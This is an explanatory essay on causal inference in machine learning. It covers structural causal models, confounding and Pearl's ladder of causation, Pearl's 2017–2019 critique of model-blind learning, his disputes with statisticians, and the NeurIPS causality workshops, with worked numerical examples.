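# How causal inference spread through machine learning in the late 2010s, and how it reached fairness and AI safety research

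## What is a structural causal model, and what does it add to a statistical one?

In the late 2010s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and some of his colleagues argued that machine learning needed explicit models of cause and effect. In the same years, researchers in algorithmic fairness and in AI safety began to draw causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. Did the two groups take the idea independently from the same sources, or did one get it from the other?

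Fairness research studies discrimination by automated decision systems in areas such as insurance, lending, hiring and policing. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) observed that most of this work tried to define fairness quantitatively, and that some of the definitions can increase discrimination, depending on how the data relate to attributes such as race.

Safety research aims to keep AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from pursuing unintended goals or causing serious harm. Some safety researchers use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for what the agent is trying to maximise.

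Both fields borrowed from causal inference, the study of how to work out the effects of actions, often from data that didn't come from an experiment. The subject is much older than modern machine learning. The geneticist Sewall Wright published path diagrams in 1921, and economists wrote systems of structural equations in the 1940s. In *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2010) presented his framework as a natural generalisation of the equations that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s.

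### From predicting to acting

A statistical model describes how variables vary together. Most machine learning fits such models. From many examples of inputs X and outcomes Y, a program estimates P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the input. These estimates can be excellent, and they are enough for many purposes, but they hold only while the conditions that produced the data stay the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, even though breeding more storks would not raise those rates.

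*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes that show the same strong correlation with a trait of an organism. Disabling gene A weakens the trait because gene A causes it, while disabling gene B has no effect on the trait because the two only share a cause. A biologist who had only the correlations could not tell which gene was which.

A causal graph supplies the missing information. It consists of variables joined by arrows, without loops, and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Much of the graph's content is in the arrows it leaves out, because omitting an arrow from A to B rules out any direct effect, while including one only allows for an effect, which might be tiny.

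A structural causal model goes further and attaches an equation to every variable. In the usual notation V stands for the observed variables, U for unobserved background factors, and F for a set of functions, one for each variable in V:

V_i := f_i(direct causes of V_i, U_i)

Kusner and colleagues used this triple (U, V, F) when they applied causal models to fairness. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) adds a fourth component, P(U), a probability distribution over the background factors. All the randomness in the model comes from U; once U is known, the equations determine everything else. Researchers often also assume that the background factors are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. The sign := marks a one-way assignment. If altitude helps determine temperature, we can't reverse the equation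 and conclude that heating a town would lower its altitude.

An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system. To compute its effects, one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, this removes all the arrows into X. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that a structural equation can look exactly like a regression equation. A regression equation describes only the data as observed. Writing a structural equation also means assuming autonomy, which is the assumption that each equation describes a mechanism that stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system.

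Confounding is an association between two variables that arises because something else causes both. When X and Y are confounded, P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, can differ from P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if someone set X to x.

### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose half the patients with some disease have a severe form and half a mild form, and that 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild patients take a certain drug. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with the drug and 30% without it, and mild patients recover 90% of the time with it and 80% without it. For 1,000 patients, this gives the following counts.

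| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't, 58% against 70%, even though the drug helps in both severity groups. This is because four fifths of those who took it were severely ill. Severity influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, so it confounds the comparison.

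To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, we delete the equation that makes drug-taking depend on severity and set drug-taking to "yes". Severity is still split half and half, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If nobody took the drug, it would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. Giving the drug to everyone instead of no one therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, even though in the raw comparison the rate was 12 points lower among people who took it.

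The calculation for the raw figure differs in a single place. The 58% comes from weighting the same two recovery rates by the mix of patients among the takers (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%), and the 70% comes from weighting them by the mix among all patients. In general, writing s for severity,

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(Y | X = x, s).

Statisticians call this adjusting for s. The formula is much older than the do-notation. Wang and colleagues trace it, under the name of direct standardisation, to epidemiological work from 1844.

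Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In an invented example by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did. The drug looks beneficial in the data because the doctors are good at picking the patients it helps.

### What would have happened

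A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had some variable been different. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier textbook, in which somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. Intervening to change people's calls from heads to tails has no effect on average, but on that flip, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

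Computing a counterfactual with a structural causal model takes three steps. Suppose the model's equation is Y = 2X + U, and someone observed X = 1 and Y = 5. To find what Y would have been had X been 0, we first infer from the observation that U = 3. We then set X to 0 and, keeping U at 3, compute Y = 3.

1. Abduction: use the observation to work out the background factor. Here U = 5 − 2 × 1 = 3.
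2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = 0.
3. Prediction: compute Y from the altered model, keeping the value of U from step 1. The answer is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

If U averages zero across the population, then the average of Y under do(X = 0) is 0. The counterfactual answer is 3 because the observation showed that this case had an unusually high background factor. Often the evidence only narrows U down to a range of values. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over U, and the counterfactual answer is also a distribution.

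Step 1 requires the equation itself, not just a graph. It also leads to a claim that nobody can confirm by observation, because the alternative never happened. Some statisticians have therefore distrusted counterfactuals or rejected them as unscientific. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge this objection and reply that people reason this way from early childhood, which is true but doesn't make the claims easier to test.

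### The ladder of causation

Pearl ranks causal questions by how much one must know to answer them. Questions about association are at the lowest level, such as how often patients who took a drug recover. Questions about intervention come next, such as how many patients would recover if everyone took the drug. Counterfactual questions are at the top, such as whether a patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it. Shpitser and Pearl set out the same three levels in a technical journal in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008), ten years before Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie popularised them as the "ladder of causation" in *The Book of Why* (2018). In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl used the ranking to criticise machine learning, on the grounds that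 answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that information at a lower level almost never determines the answers at a higher one. They showed how to take a model and build a second one that matches it at the lower level but differs at the higher level. In their simplest examples, half of the patients take a treatment, and the recovery rate is one half both among those who take it and among those who don't.

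Those observations are consistent with a treatment that does nothing, but also with one that would save a quarter of all patients, who happen never to take it. In the second case, giving everyone the treatment would raise recovery from one half to three quarters. No amount of passive observation would reveal this, so association alone doesn't determine the effect of an intervention.

Suppose that in a perfect randomised trial, half the patients in each arm recover and half die. The treatment may have no effect on anybody, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results, but for a patient who took the treatment and died, the chance of survival without it would have been 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

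The drug example has the same gap in a milder form. A trial cannot determine the chance that a severely ill patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it. It would show that 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 30% without it, but not how far the two groups overlap. If everyone who recovers unaided would also recover on the drug, this patient had no chance without it. If the 30% who recover unaided all belong to the 50% whom the drug fails, the chance was 60%. Every figure in between is also consistent with the trial.

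In the theorem, "almost" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one in which two levels coincide. Intervention and counterfactuals do coincide in some exceptional models, for instance when Y is a copy of X. Association and intervention never coincide, because without further assumptions, observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also contains this result.

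The theorem concerns data alone, and assumptions can supply what the data lack. In the drug example, these were the graph and the claim that nothing except severity influences both drug-taking and recovery. A short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, lists what each higher layer requires. Interventional probabilities can come from randomised trials or from a causal graph combined with data, while counterfactual ones require structural equations, or at least some of their properties. The hierarchy's definitions and the theorem are still the standard starting point. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) begins with them, then measures how far an investigator must move beyond the observed data to resolve a disagreement between models.

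### Reading a graph

Analysts use d-separation to work out from a graph which variables must be independent after conditioning on others, which means holding them fixed. They follow every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check the variables along it. In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B, and conditioning on B blocks the path. In a fork, A ← B → C, the common cause B makes A and C vary together, and conditioning on B again blocks the path. In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless the analyst conditions on B or on any effect of B. For example, if either of two unrelated diseases can put a person in hospital, then among hospital patients, those who lack one disease are more likely to have the other. When the chosen variables block every path between A and C, they d-separate A from C, and in a model with that graph and independent background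 factors, A and C are independent given those variables.

For causal questions, analysts use the rule to choose which variables to adjust for. In the drug example, a path runs from drug-taking back to severity and on to recovery. This path is a fork, so adjusting for severity blocks it. Pearl's back-door criterion generalises the idea. The chosen variables must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, and none of them may be an effect of the treatment. Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse, because adjusting for a collider creates an association where there was none.

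### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians, epidemiologists and economists use potential outcomes instead of graphs. Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974. Each unit has one potential outcome for each possible treatment. A patient, for example, has outcome Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because the patient either took the drug or did not, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data.

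Average effects are easier to estimate, given some assumptions. The treatment must be well defined, and treating one patient must not affect another. Vaccines violate this second condition because they also protect unvaccinated people. Most importantly, among patients with the same measured characteristics, who gets the treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes. Statisticians call this ignorability, and it serves the same purpose as blocking the back-door paths in a graph.

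The two notations are equivalent in that each can be translated into the other. In a structural causal model, a patient's potential outcome is the value Y takes when we hold that patient's background factors U fixed and set the treatment by intervention. Wang and colleagues also describe the reverse construction, in which a variable's background factor is the full list of its potential outcomes, and its function picks the entry that matches the values its causes actually took. This requires that an intervention on every variable makes sense, which is debatable for some variables.

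The choice of notation still matters even though the frameworks are equivalent in this sense. A researcher who works with potential outcomes usually assumes only what a particular effect requires, while one who writes down a structural causal model makes assumptions about the whole system. The do-notation on its own is weaker than either because it cannot express the effect of the drug among the patients who actually took it. In the example, that effect is 18 points, larger than the 15 for all patients, because severe patients gain more and are more likely to take the drug.

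### What the data cannot check

In both notations the conclusions depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully check, and changing one arrow can change the conclusion. Suppose that the doctors in the drug example recorded severity a week after treatment began, and that the drug makes the disease severe in some patients. The arrow between the two then runs from drug to severity. The table of 1,000 patients stays the same, but severity is no longer a confounder. If there are no other confounders, the raw comparison is the causal effect, and the drug lowers recovery from 70% to 58%. Both graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence that a statistical test could refute. Choosing between them requires knowing when the doctors recorded severity, which collecting more patients would not reveal.

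Methods for learning graphs from data can sometimes narrow the choice of graph. A collider leaves a pattern of independence that distinguishes it from a chain or a fork, but chains and forks leave the same pattern. Methods that rely on these patterns also assume that effects along different paths do not cancel out. Stronger assumptions about the equations can settle the direction of an arrow, for instance that they are linear and the background noise is not normally distributed. In a table comparing types of model, Schölkopf and colleagues put "yes" under learning from data for statistical models and a question mark for causal ones.

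Randomised experiments remove much of the difficulty, because a coin flip replaces everything that would otherwise influence who gets the treatment. They do not guarantee autonomy, since giving a treatment can change how patients behave or how they report their symptoms. They also cannot test everything in a structural causal model. Wang and colleagues count the restrictions for the smallest interesting case, with one characteristic, one treatment and one outcome, each taking two values. A full description of the potential outcomes has 127 free parameters. Assuming no unmeasured confounding reduces this to 123, and a structural causal model with independent background factors reduces it to 19. Estimating the average effect of the treatment requires none of the 104 extra restrictions. Most of them link what would happen under incompatible treatments or circumstances, so even a randomised trial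 could not test them.

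## Why did Judea Pearl say that machine learning could not do without causal models?

Pearl was criticising a field he had helped to build. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, which made it practical for computers to reason from evidence to a probable explanation, such as from a patient's fever to malaria. In 2011 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for that work. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said he felt like an apostate because he had left prediction and diagnosis to study cause and effect, while many of his colleagues had continued to work on them.

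Pearl presented the argument to machine learning researchers in December 2017 at "What If?", a workshop that followed the NIPS conference in Long Beach. On the outline slide of his talk, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning*, Pearl (2017) called model-blind machine learning a curve-fitting exercise, "slow and dumb". He posted a technical report with the talk and had revised it by mid-January 2018 as *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

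### Stuck on the first rung

Pearl called a system "model-blind" or "model-free" if it adjusts its parameters to fit the data it receives without representing the processes that produced them. Being a statistical model does not by itself make a neural network a model in his sense. In the January report he compared this kind of learning with natural selection, which took millions of years to give eagles and snakes superb vision, while humans built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand. He attributed the difference to a mental blueprint of the world, which people can alter in imagination to work out what would happen if they acted, or what would have happened had they acted differently.

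Pearl's argument rests on the ladder of causation. A system that learns only from observed data has information from the first level, so it cannot answer questions about interventions, however much data it has.

Pearl liked to illustrate this with prices. In *AI Can't Reason Why*, an essay for the Wall Street Journal, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) imagined a drugstore that uses a program called Charlie to set its prices. The store's records show no correlation between the price of toothpaste and sales, so Charlie recommends a higher price. A month later, sales have dropped. The records showed no correlation because the previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did. This time only the store raised its price, so customers shopped elsewhere.

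One questioner at the workshop objected that deep learning is more than curve fitting, because researchers work hard to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on new examples. In *NIPS 2017*, a blog post from the following week, Pearl (2017) replied that such a system still optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them, which puts it back on the first rung.

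The drug example supports his argument. Suppose a researcher trains a model on some of the 1,000 patients and tests it on the rest. The model will pass the test, because the other patients also recover about 58% of the time with the drug and 70% without it. Anyone who mistakes this difference for the drug's effect will still conclude that the drug does harm.

Pearl answered four other questions in the same post. He said the phrase "causal revolution" summed up a remark by the political scientist Gary King, that people had learned more about causal inference in the last few decades than in all earlier history. He wrote that graphs and potential outcomes give the same estimates if they start from the same assumptions. Filling in a table of missing potential outcomes works only under assumptions of ignorability, and he thought nobody could judge those assumptions without a graph. When asked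 why economists avoid graphs, he compared the economists to the Church astronomers who avoided the telescope.

### The seven tasks

In the January report Pearl described an "inference engine" that takes a question, data, and a graph of assumptions. From the graph and the question it derives an estimand, a formula for computing the answer from data. It then computes an estimate and checks whether the data fit the graph. For a graph like the one in the drug example, the estimand is the adjustment formula, and there is nothing to check because the graph has no testable implications. Pearl did see a use for deep learning here, since it is good at estimating the quantities in the formula from sparse data.

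He then listed seven tasks that such an engine makes possible and that, he said, the learning systems of the day could not do.

1. *Stating assumptions openly.* A graph lets other people judge whether the assumptions are plausible, and d-separation gives the independences that the data should show if they are true.
2. *Controlling confounding.* The back-door criterion picks the variables to adjust for. Where it fails, an analyst can turn to the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(X = x) into one that contains only observable probabilities. If no rewriting exists, the engine reports failure.
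3. *Computing counterfactuals.* This includes questions about the causes of a known effect, such as how likely it is that Joe's swimming was a necessary cause of his death.
4. *Separating direct from indirect effects.* Mediation analysis asks how much of the effect of X on Y passes through a third variable, Z.
5. *Coping with changed conditions.* A system trained in one environment often fails in another. If a graph marks the mechanisms that differ, the do-calculus can determine what carries over.
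6. *Recovering from missing data.* A graph that includes the reasons why values are missing can show which quantities an analyst can still estimate.
7. *Discovering causes.* Under mild assumptions, patterns of independence in the data narrow down the graphs that could have produced them, sometimes far enough to answer a causal question.

The second task contains the least obvious result. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and that an unmeasured gene influences both smoking and cancer. Nobody can adjust for the gene. But if nothing confounds smoking and tar, the raw association between them is the effect of one on the other. The only back-door path from tar to cancer runs through smoking, so adjusting for smoking gives the effect of tar on cancer. Putting the two steps together, with t for the amount of tar and x′ for each possible level of smoking, gives

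P(cancer | do(smoking = x)) = Σ_t P(t | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(cancer | t, x′).

Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from observational data. This formula, called the front-door formula, shows that a causal graph can be useful even when the confounder is unmeasured. But the result depends heavily on the graph. If smoking harms the lungs by any route other than tar, the formula gives the wrong answer.

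Mediation matters for later fairness research. One of Pearl's five motivating questions in the report was whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination. In a comment under Pearl (2018), in *2018 Winter Update*, he added that the mediation formula was an attempt to emulate the legal definition of discrimination in counterfactual language.

Machine learning researchers already worked on the problems of changed conditions and missing data, under names such as "domain adaptation" and "transfer learning". Pearl complained that they looked for solutions at the level of association. For example, a trial in one city might find that a treatment works better in the young than in the old. If a second city differs only in the ages of its people, an analyst can reweight the age-specific effects by that city's age mix. If the cities differ in how the treatment works, reweighting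 by age won't help, so the analyst has to know which kind of difference it is.

Suppose some data are missing because people with high incomes often refuse to state their income, and nothing else influences who refuses. The average income among those who answer is then lower than the true average. But the relation between income and spending among them is still correct, because at any given income, people who answer spend the same on average as people who don't. Both conclusions are easy to see in a graph with an arrow from income to refusal.

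The list is better support for the claim that causal models are useful than for the claim that machine learning can't do without them. The first six tasks start from a graph that somebody has supplied, and Pearl says little in the report about how a machine would get one for a new situation. Only the seventh task, causal discovery, addresses that, and it works "in certain circumstances". Pearl also didn't report any experiment in which a learning system failed at one of the tasks and then succeeded with a causal model.

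### From seven pillars to seven tools

Pearl revised the text for over a year, and some of the changes affected the claim itself. On his last slide in December 2017, he concluded that human-level AI cannot emerge from model-blind learning machines. In January 2018, he wrote that it cannot emerge "solely" from them and needs data and models to work together. He also used terms loosely, writing of a "model-free" mode in the January report but using "model-blind" in the abstract printed with it, which was for his keynote at a web search conference that February. A footnote gives the two terms as synonyms.

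Pearl called the seven tasks "sparks" in the report's title and "pillars" in its text, then renamed them "tools" during 2018. That September, The Morning Paper used the new title for a blog post explaining the work to software engineers, *The seven tools of causal inference with reflections on machine learning* (2018). The final version of the report appeared in March 2019 as the cover feature of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals.

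In that version, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) dropped the eagles and telescopes and began with three obstacles to human-level AI. Machine learning researchers had themselves noted the first two, that their systems fail in new circumstances and cannot explain their outputs. Pearl added that the systems do not grasp cause and effect, and he now called causal understanding necessary "though not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. In the January report he had written that machine learning could not reason about actions, but in the article he wrote "(novel)" actions. He now wrote that robustness "in its broadest form" requires a causal model. He also added that the theoretical barriers do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, and that every causal conclusion depends on whether the assumed graph is true.

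Another late change went the other way. In a November 2018 preprint of *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) postulated that overcoming the three obstacles requires causal modelling tools. In the printed article, he instead promised to show that the tools can overcome them. The first claim is that the tools are necessary and the second is that they are sufficient, and neither implies the other. The seven tasks give some support to the printed claim, at least where someone knows the right causal graph.

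### The wider public

*The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie, came out on 15 May 2018, and the press took up its criticism of AI. In an interview with Quanta that month, Pearl said that deep learning, despite its successes, was still only "curve fitting". He also said that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He forecast that in perhaps ten years people would program conceptual models of reality into machines, and that machines would later propose such models themselves and test them against evidence.

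In June, Pearl (2018) complained in *Updates on The Book of Why* that Quanta, the Wall Street Journal and The Times of London had presented his criticisms as general impediments to AI. He wrote that the more important part of the book describes how causal models get around the limits. His criticisms continued to spread, and by August 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had cited the January report in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*.

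Some machine learning researchers took up the constructive half of Pearl's argument. According to *Artificial Inference*, a mid-2018 newsletter from Phenomenal World, the Quanta interview caused much discussion among them. Ferenc Huszár, who joined in, had come across the do-calculus every two or three years since he was an undergraduate, but had always put it aside as difficult or impractical. In *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), he called it "basic hygiene" for people who work with data and said he was embarrassed to have ignored it.

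Huszár's example is the barometer on an espresso machine. The reading predicts the pressure in the boiler, so P(pressure | reading) changes with the reading. Moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the boiler, so P(pressure | do(reading)) is the same for every reading. He pointed out that this is also an ordinary conditional probability, but in the joint distribution we would observe if somebody moved the needle. Supervised learning can estimate it from experimental data. Without an experiment, one needs a causal graph to estimate it from observational data.

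Huszár also told his readers not to see causal inference as a rival to deep learning. A graph and the do-calculus determine which quantity to estimate, and a neural network can then estimate it. Pearl's inference engine divides the work in the same way. Huszár later wrote three more posts, including *Causal Inference 3*, on counterfactuals, after the statistician David Blei remarked at a panel on how hard counterfactuals are to explain.

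### A theorem and a forecast

In the Quanta interview, Pearl said that associations are not enough, and that this is "a mathematical fact, not opinion". He meant that observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions, which is beyond dispute. It takes at least four further premises to conclude that systems built by machine learning will stay short of human-level intelligence until someone equips them with causal models. Readers of the interview could easily take that forecast to be as certain as the mathematics.

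- Learning systems receive nothing but passive observations. An agent that acts, or a data set that includes experiments, falls outside the theorem.
- Nothing else supplies the missing assumptions. In practice, designers build assumptions into a system when they choose its structure and its training.
- Human-level intelligence requires answers that the data cannot settle. The theorem rules out certainty, but a system could still guess well if the world tends to follow regular patterns. People also act on causal beliefs that they have never tested.
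- A learning system cannot form a causal model by itself.

Pearl qualified the last of these claims, since he expected machines to propose their own models one day. He still claimed that a system without any model of reality, whatever its source, will not reach human-level intelligence. That is plausible, but it is close to true by definition if intelligence includes the ability to imagine alternatives. It also does not settle whether a given neural network lacks such a model. Finding out would require testing the network, and Pearl's argument in these years was theoretical. He later told Amstat News (2023) that he had given up the premise about passive observations for systems trained on text, because text may contain information from the higher levels.

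### Agents and experiments

Critics at the time attacked the same premise. Huszár thought Pearl's charge of curve fitting was overstated and conveniently ignored reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Such a program gets its data by intervening. In the January report, Pearl himself had written that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with their surroundings, and that AI planners do so by taking the actions available to them.

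In their newspaper essay, Pearl and Mackenzie accepted that current systems could reach the higher rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation, but only in domains with inviolable rules, such as chess. In his 2019 article, Pearl proposed causal tools for evaluating policies that use actions not tried in training. By 2023 he placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder.

This seems about right for an agent that learns by trial and error alone. It can learn the effects of the actions it tries, in the environment where it tries them. No agent can repeatedly try a national ban on cigarettes to see what happens, and even unlimited experiments do not determine counterfactuals. But the reply greatly narrows the argument from the ladder, which now applies only to systems that observe without acting, rather than to machine learning in general.

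Web companies, which employed many machine learning researchers, also ran experiments routinely. They randomly assigned visitors to one of two versions of a page and compared the results. They also used off-policy estimation, which uses the records of an old decision rule to predict how a new one would perform. Suppose a website chooses adverts at random and shows advert A to 9,000 visitors and advert B to 1,000, of whom 50 click. Each visitor had a 10% chance of seeing B, so the analyst counts each click ten times and estimates that B would have received 500 clicks, a rate of 5%, if all 10,000 visitors had seen it. The method needs no causal graph because the site's random choice rules out confounding, but it fails for any advert that the old rule never showed.

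All of this is consistent with the ladder, since Pearl counted randomised trials as a source of second-level information. But it weakens his picture of a field that had hardly noticed the problem. In *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2016) had already studied how far prediction can guide decisions when the data are observational, such as transaction records.

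### The quarrel with statisticians

Pearl criticized statistics at least as harshly as machine learning, and statisticians objected. One of them, Kevin Gray, doubted in June 2018 that a causal revolution had solved problems that generations of his colleagues could not. He cited Simpson's paradox, the reversal seen in the drug example, and wrote that researchers had long ago learned to look out for it. Pearl replied that looking out for the paradox does not tell anyone whether to trust the overall figures or the separate ones. He was right, because the choice in the drug example depended on whether severity came before treatment, which the table does not record.

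The longest exchange was with the statistician Andrew Gelman, who reviewed *The Book of Why* in January 2019. Gelman praised much of the book but was baffled that Pearl kept "taking statistical problems" and wrapping them in a causal structure. He recommended that Pearl recognise that regression, machine learning and other statistical methods solve real problems in causal inference. Pearl refused, because those methods cannot represent causal assumptions. For example, deciding which groups to adjust a result for takes causal knowledge.

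Gelman answered that he and Pearl agreed that data analysis alone cannot solve causal problems, and that by "apparatus" he had meant to include the assumptions statisticians add. Pearl welcomed this but held that most statisticians simply assume ignorability, when they should derive what to estimate from an account of how the variables influence one another. In his toy problem, education raises skill, skill alone determines salary, and the task is to find the effect of education on salary. If nothing confounds these variables, comparing salaries across education levels without adjustment gives the answer, but an analyst who adjusts for every available variable, including skill, will find no effect.

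Pearl later noted that nobody had sent him even an attempted solution. He took this as evidence that people who work with potential outcomes do not start from an understanding of the mechanism. A lack of attempts from blog readers is weak evidence for this, and Pearl acknowledged that his own textbook treats the problem in both notations. Gelman said he had toy problems of his own and proposed a division of labour.

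Pearl and Gelman never agreed about how scientists had answered causal questions before Pearl's work. The publisher's description of the book credited a calculus developed by "Pearl and others" with enabling scientists to answer questions such as whether a drug cured an illness. Gelman objected that scientists had answered such questions before Pearl and still did so by other methods. Pearl replied that they had done so by trial and error, not by mathematical analysis.

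Pearl's stronger statements on this are hard to defend. He wrote that only a few decades earlier, scientists could not write an equation for the fact that mud does not cause rain. But Wright's path diagrams of 1921 could represent this by leaving out an arrow, and Neyman's notation of 1923 could state it too. The newer achievement was a general procedure for deciding from a graph which causal questions a given kind of data can answer. Even the claim that statistics needs an extra vocabulary for causation is still disputed. *Position* (2025) argues that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for causal inference, and that Pearl's tools are useful but unnecessary.

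## How did causal inference spread through NeurIPS, and how far did it get?

NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) is the largest machine learning conference. One-day workshops follow its main programme, and a few organisers for each one pick a subject, invite speakers and accept short papers. At least one workshop every year from 2016 to 2021 dealt with causal inference. Pearl spoke in Long Beach in 2017 as a guest at a workshop series that other people had started for rather different reasons. If fairness and safety researchers both picked up causal graphs from the wider machine learning field, these workshops are an obvious place for them to have done so.

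### Before the series

In December 2008 Isabelle Guyon, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf held a causality workshop at NIPS in Whistler, Canada. They wrote in the announcement, *Causality*, that neither machine learning nor statistics had yet fully embraced causal modelling, although a small community, mostly statisticians and philosophers, had worked on it since the 1980s. Pearl made much the same complaint nine years later, more harshly.

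Pearl contributed in 2008 too. In the proceedings, PMLR's *Causality* (2008), his paper "Causal Inference" comes directly before "Beware of the DAG!" by the statistician Philip Dawid. Dawid used directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) himself, but he thought researchers were too quick to read causes into them. A graph can simply record which variables are independent of which, and used that way, A → B → C and A ← B ← C record the same independencies. Treating the arrows as causes adds a claim about what would happen under intervention. Dawid wanted that claim stated and defended separately, whereas Pearl drew graphs in order to make such claims.

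Thirteen of the volume's 21 papers were more practical. They were entries in a set of challenges in which participants swapped data sets and tried to infer the causal relationships in the data.

The organisers of another workshop, described in NIPS (2013), ran a larger contest. They supplied hundreds of pairs of real variables with a known causal direction, from fields such as climatology and medicine, and mixed in pairs that were independent or merely correlated. For each pair of variables A and B, entrants had to compute a score that was strongly positive if A caused B, strongly negative if B caused A, and near zero if neither caused the other. With only two variables, there was no third to condition on, so entrants could not use the independence patterns that distinguish a collider from a chain.

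One way to tell cause from effect is to look at the noise. Suppose altitude determines temperature through a smooth curve plus independent noise. The scatter around the curve is then the same at every altitude. If we instead predict altitude from temperature, the scatter will usually vary with temperature, which suggests that altitude is the cause. This only works if the noise really is additive and independent. The contest's organisers had a related worry that data sets whose causes are known may not resemble the ones whose causes people want to find.

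They also mentioned a different approach by Léon Bottou and others, who made tiny random changes to where adverts appeared on web pages and used the results to estimate the effects of larger changes. This approach was much closer to the topics of the next workshops.

### Learning from clicks

Ricardo Silva and John Shawe-Taylor of University College London, with Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell, ran the NIPS workshop *What If?* in Barcelona on 10 December 2016. Silva soon co-authored *Counterfactual Fairness*. The organisers asked, for example, what passengers would do if some railways closed. Their call for papers listed selection bias, bandit algorithms and online systems such as search, recommendation and ad placement.

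A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several actions, such as showing a particular advert, and observes the reward only for the action it chose. This is the same missing-data problem as in potential outcomes, which is why people who worked on adverts became interested in causal inference.

The talks in the workshop book, NIPS (2016), were mostly of this practical kind. David Blei spoke about recommendation. People choose what to watch, so a horror film that only horror fans see will get better ratings than it would if everybody saw it. Blei and his co-authors modelled how users come across items, used that model to correct the ratings, and found that their system generalised better to new data. Suchi Saria estimated how the blood pressure and heart rate of intensive-care patients would respond to six types of treatment. John Langford talked about bandits. Elias Bareinboim, a former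 student of Pearl's, gave the opening talk, on combining data from different sources.

A year later the workshop was called *From 'What If?' To 'What Next?'*, and Panagiotis Toulis and Alexander Volfovsky introduced it. Its NeurIPS announcement concentrated on systems that produce the data they later learn from. For example, a recommender that shows only action films will collect clicks only on action films. The organisers also set a competition on several gigabytes of records from a real ad placement system, supplied by the advertising company Criteo.

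Among the recent advances they listed was double machine learning, which is a good example of what the two fields were offering each other. One model predicts the treatment from a patient's characteristics and a second predicts the outcome. The analyst subtracts both predictions from the data and fits a line to what is left:

(outcome − predicted outcome) ≈ effect × (treatment − predicted treatment).

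In the drug example from earlier, 80% of severe patients took the drug and 46% recovered. Those who took it therefore exceed the predictions by 0.2 for the treatment and by 0.04 for recovery, and the ratio of the two is the 20-point effect among severe patients. Fitting one line to all 1,000 patients gives 0.15, the same 15 points as before. (When effects differ between groups the method gives a weighted average of them, and here the weights happen to be equal.)

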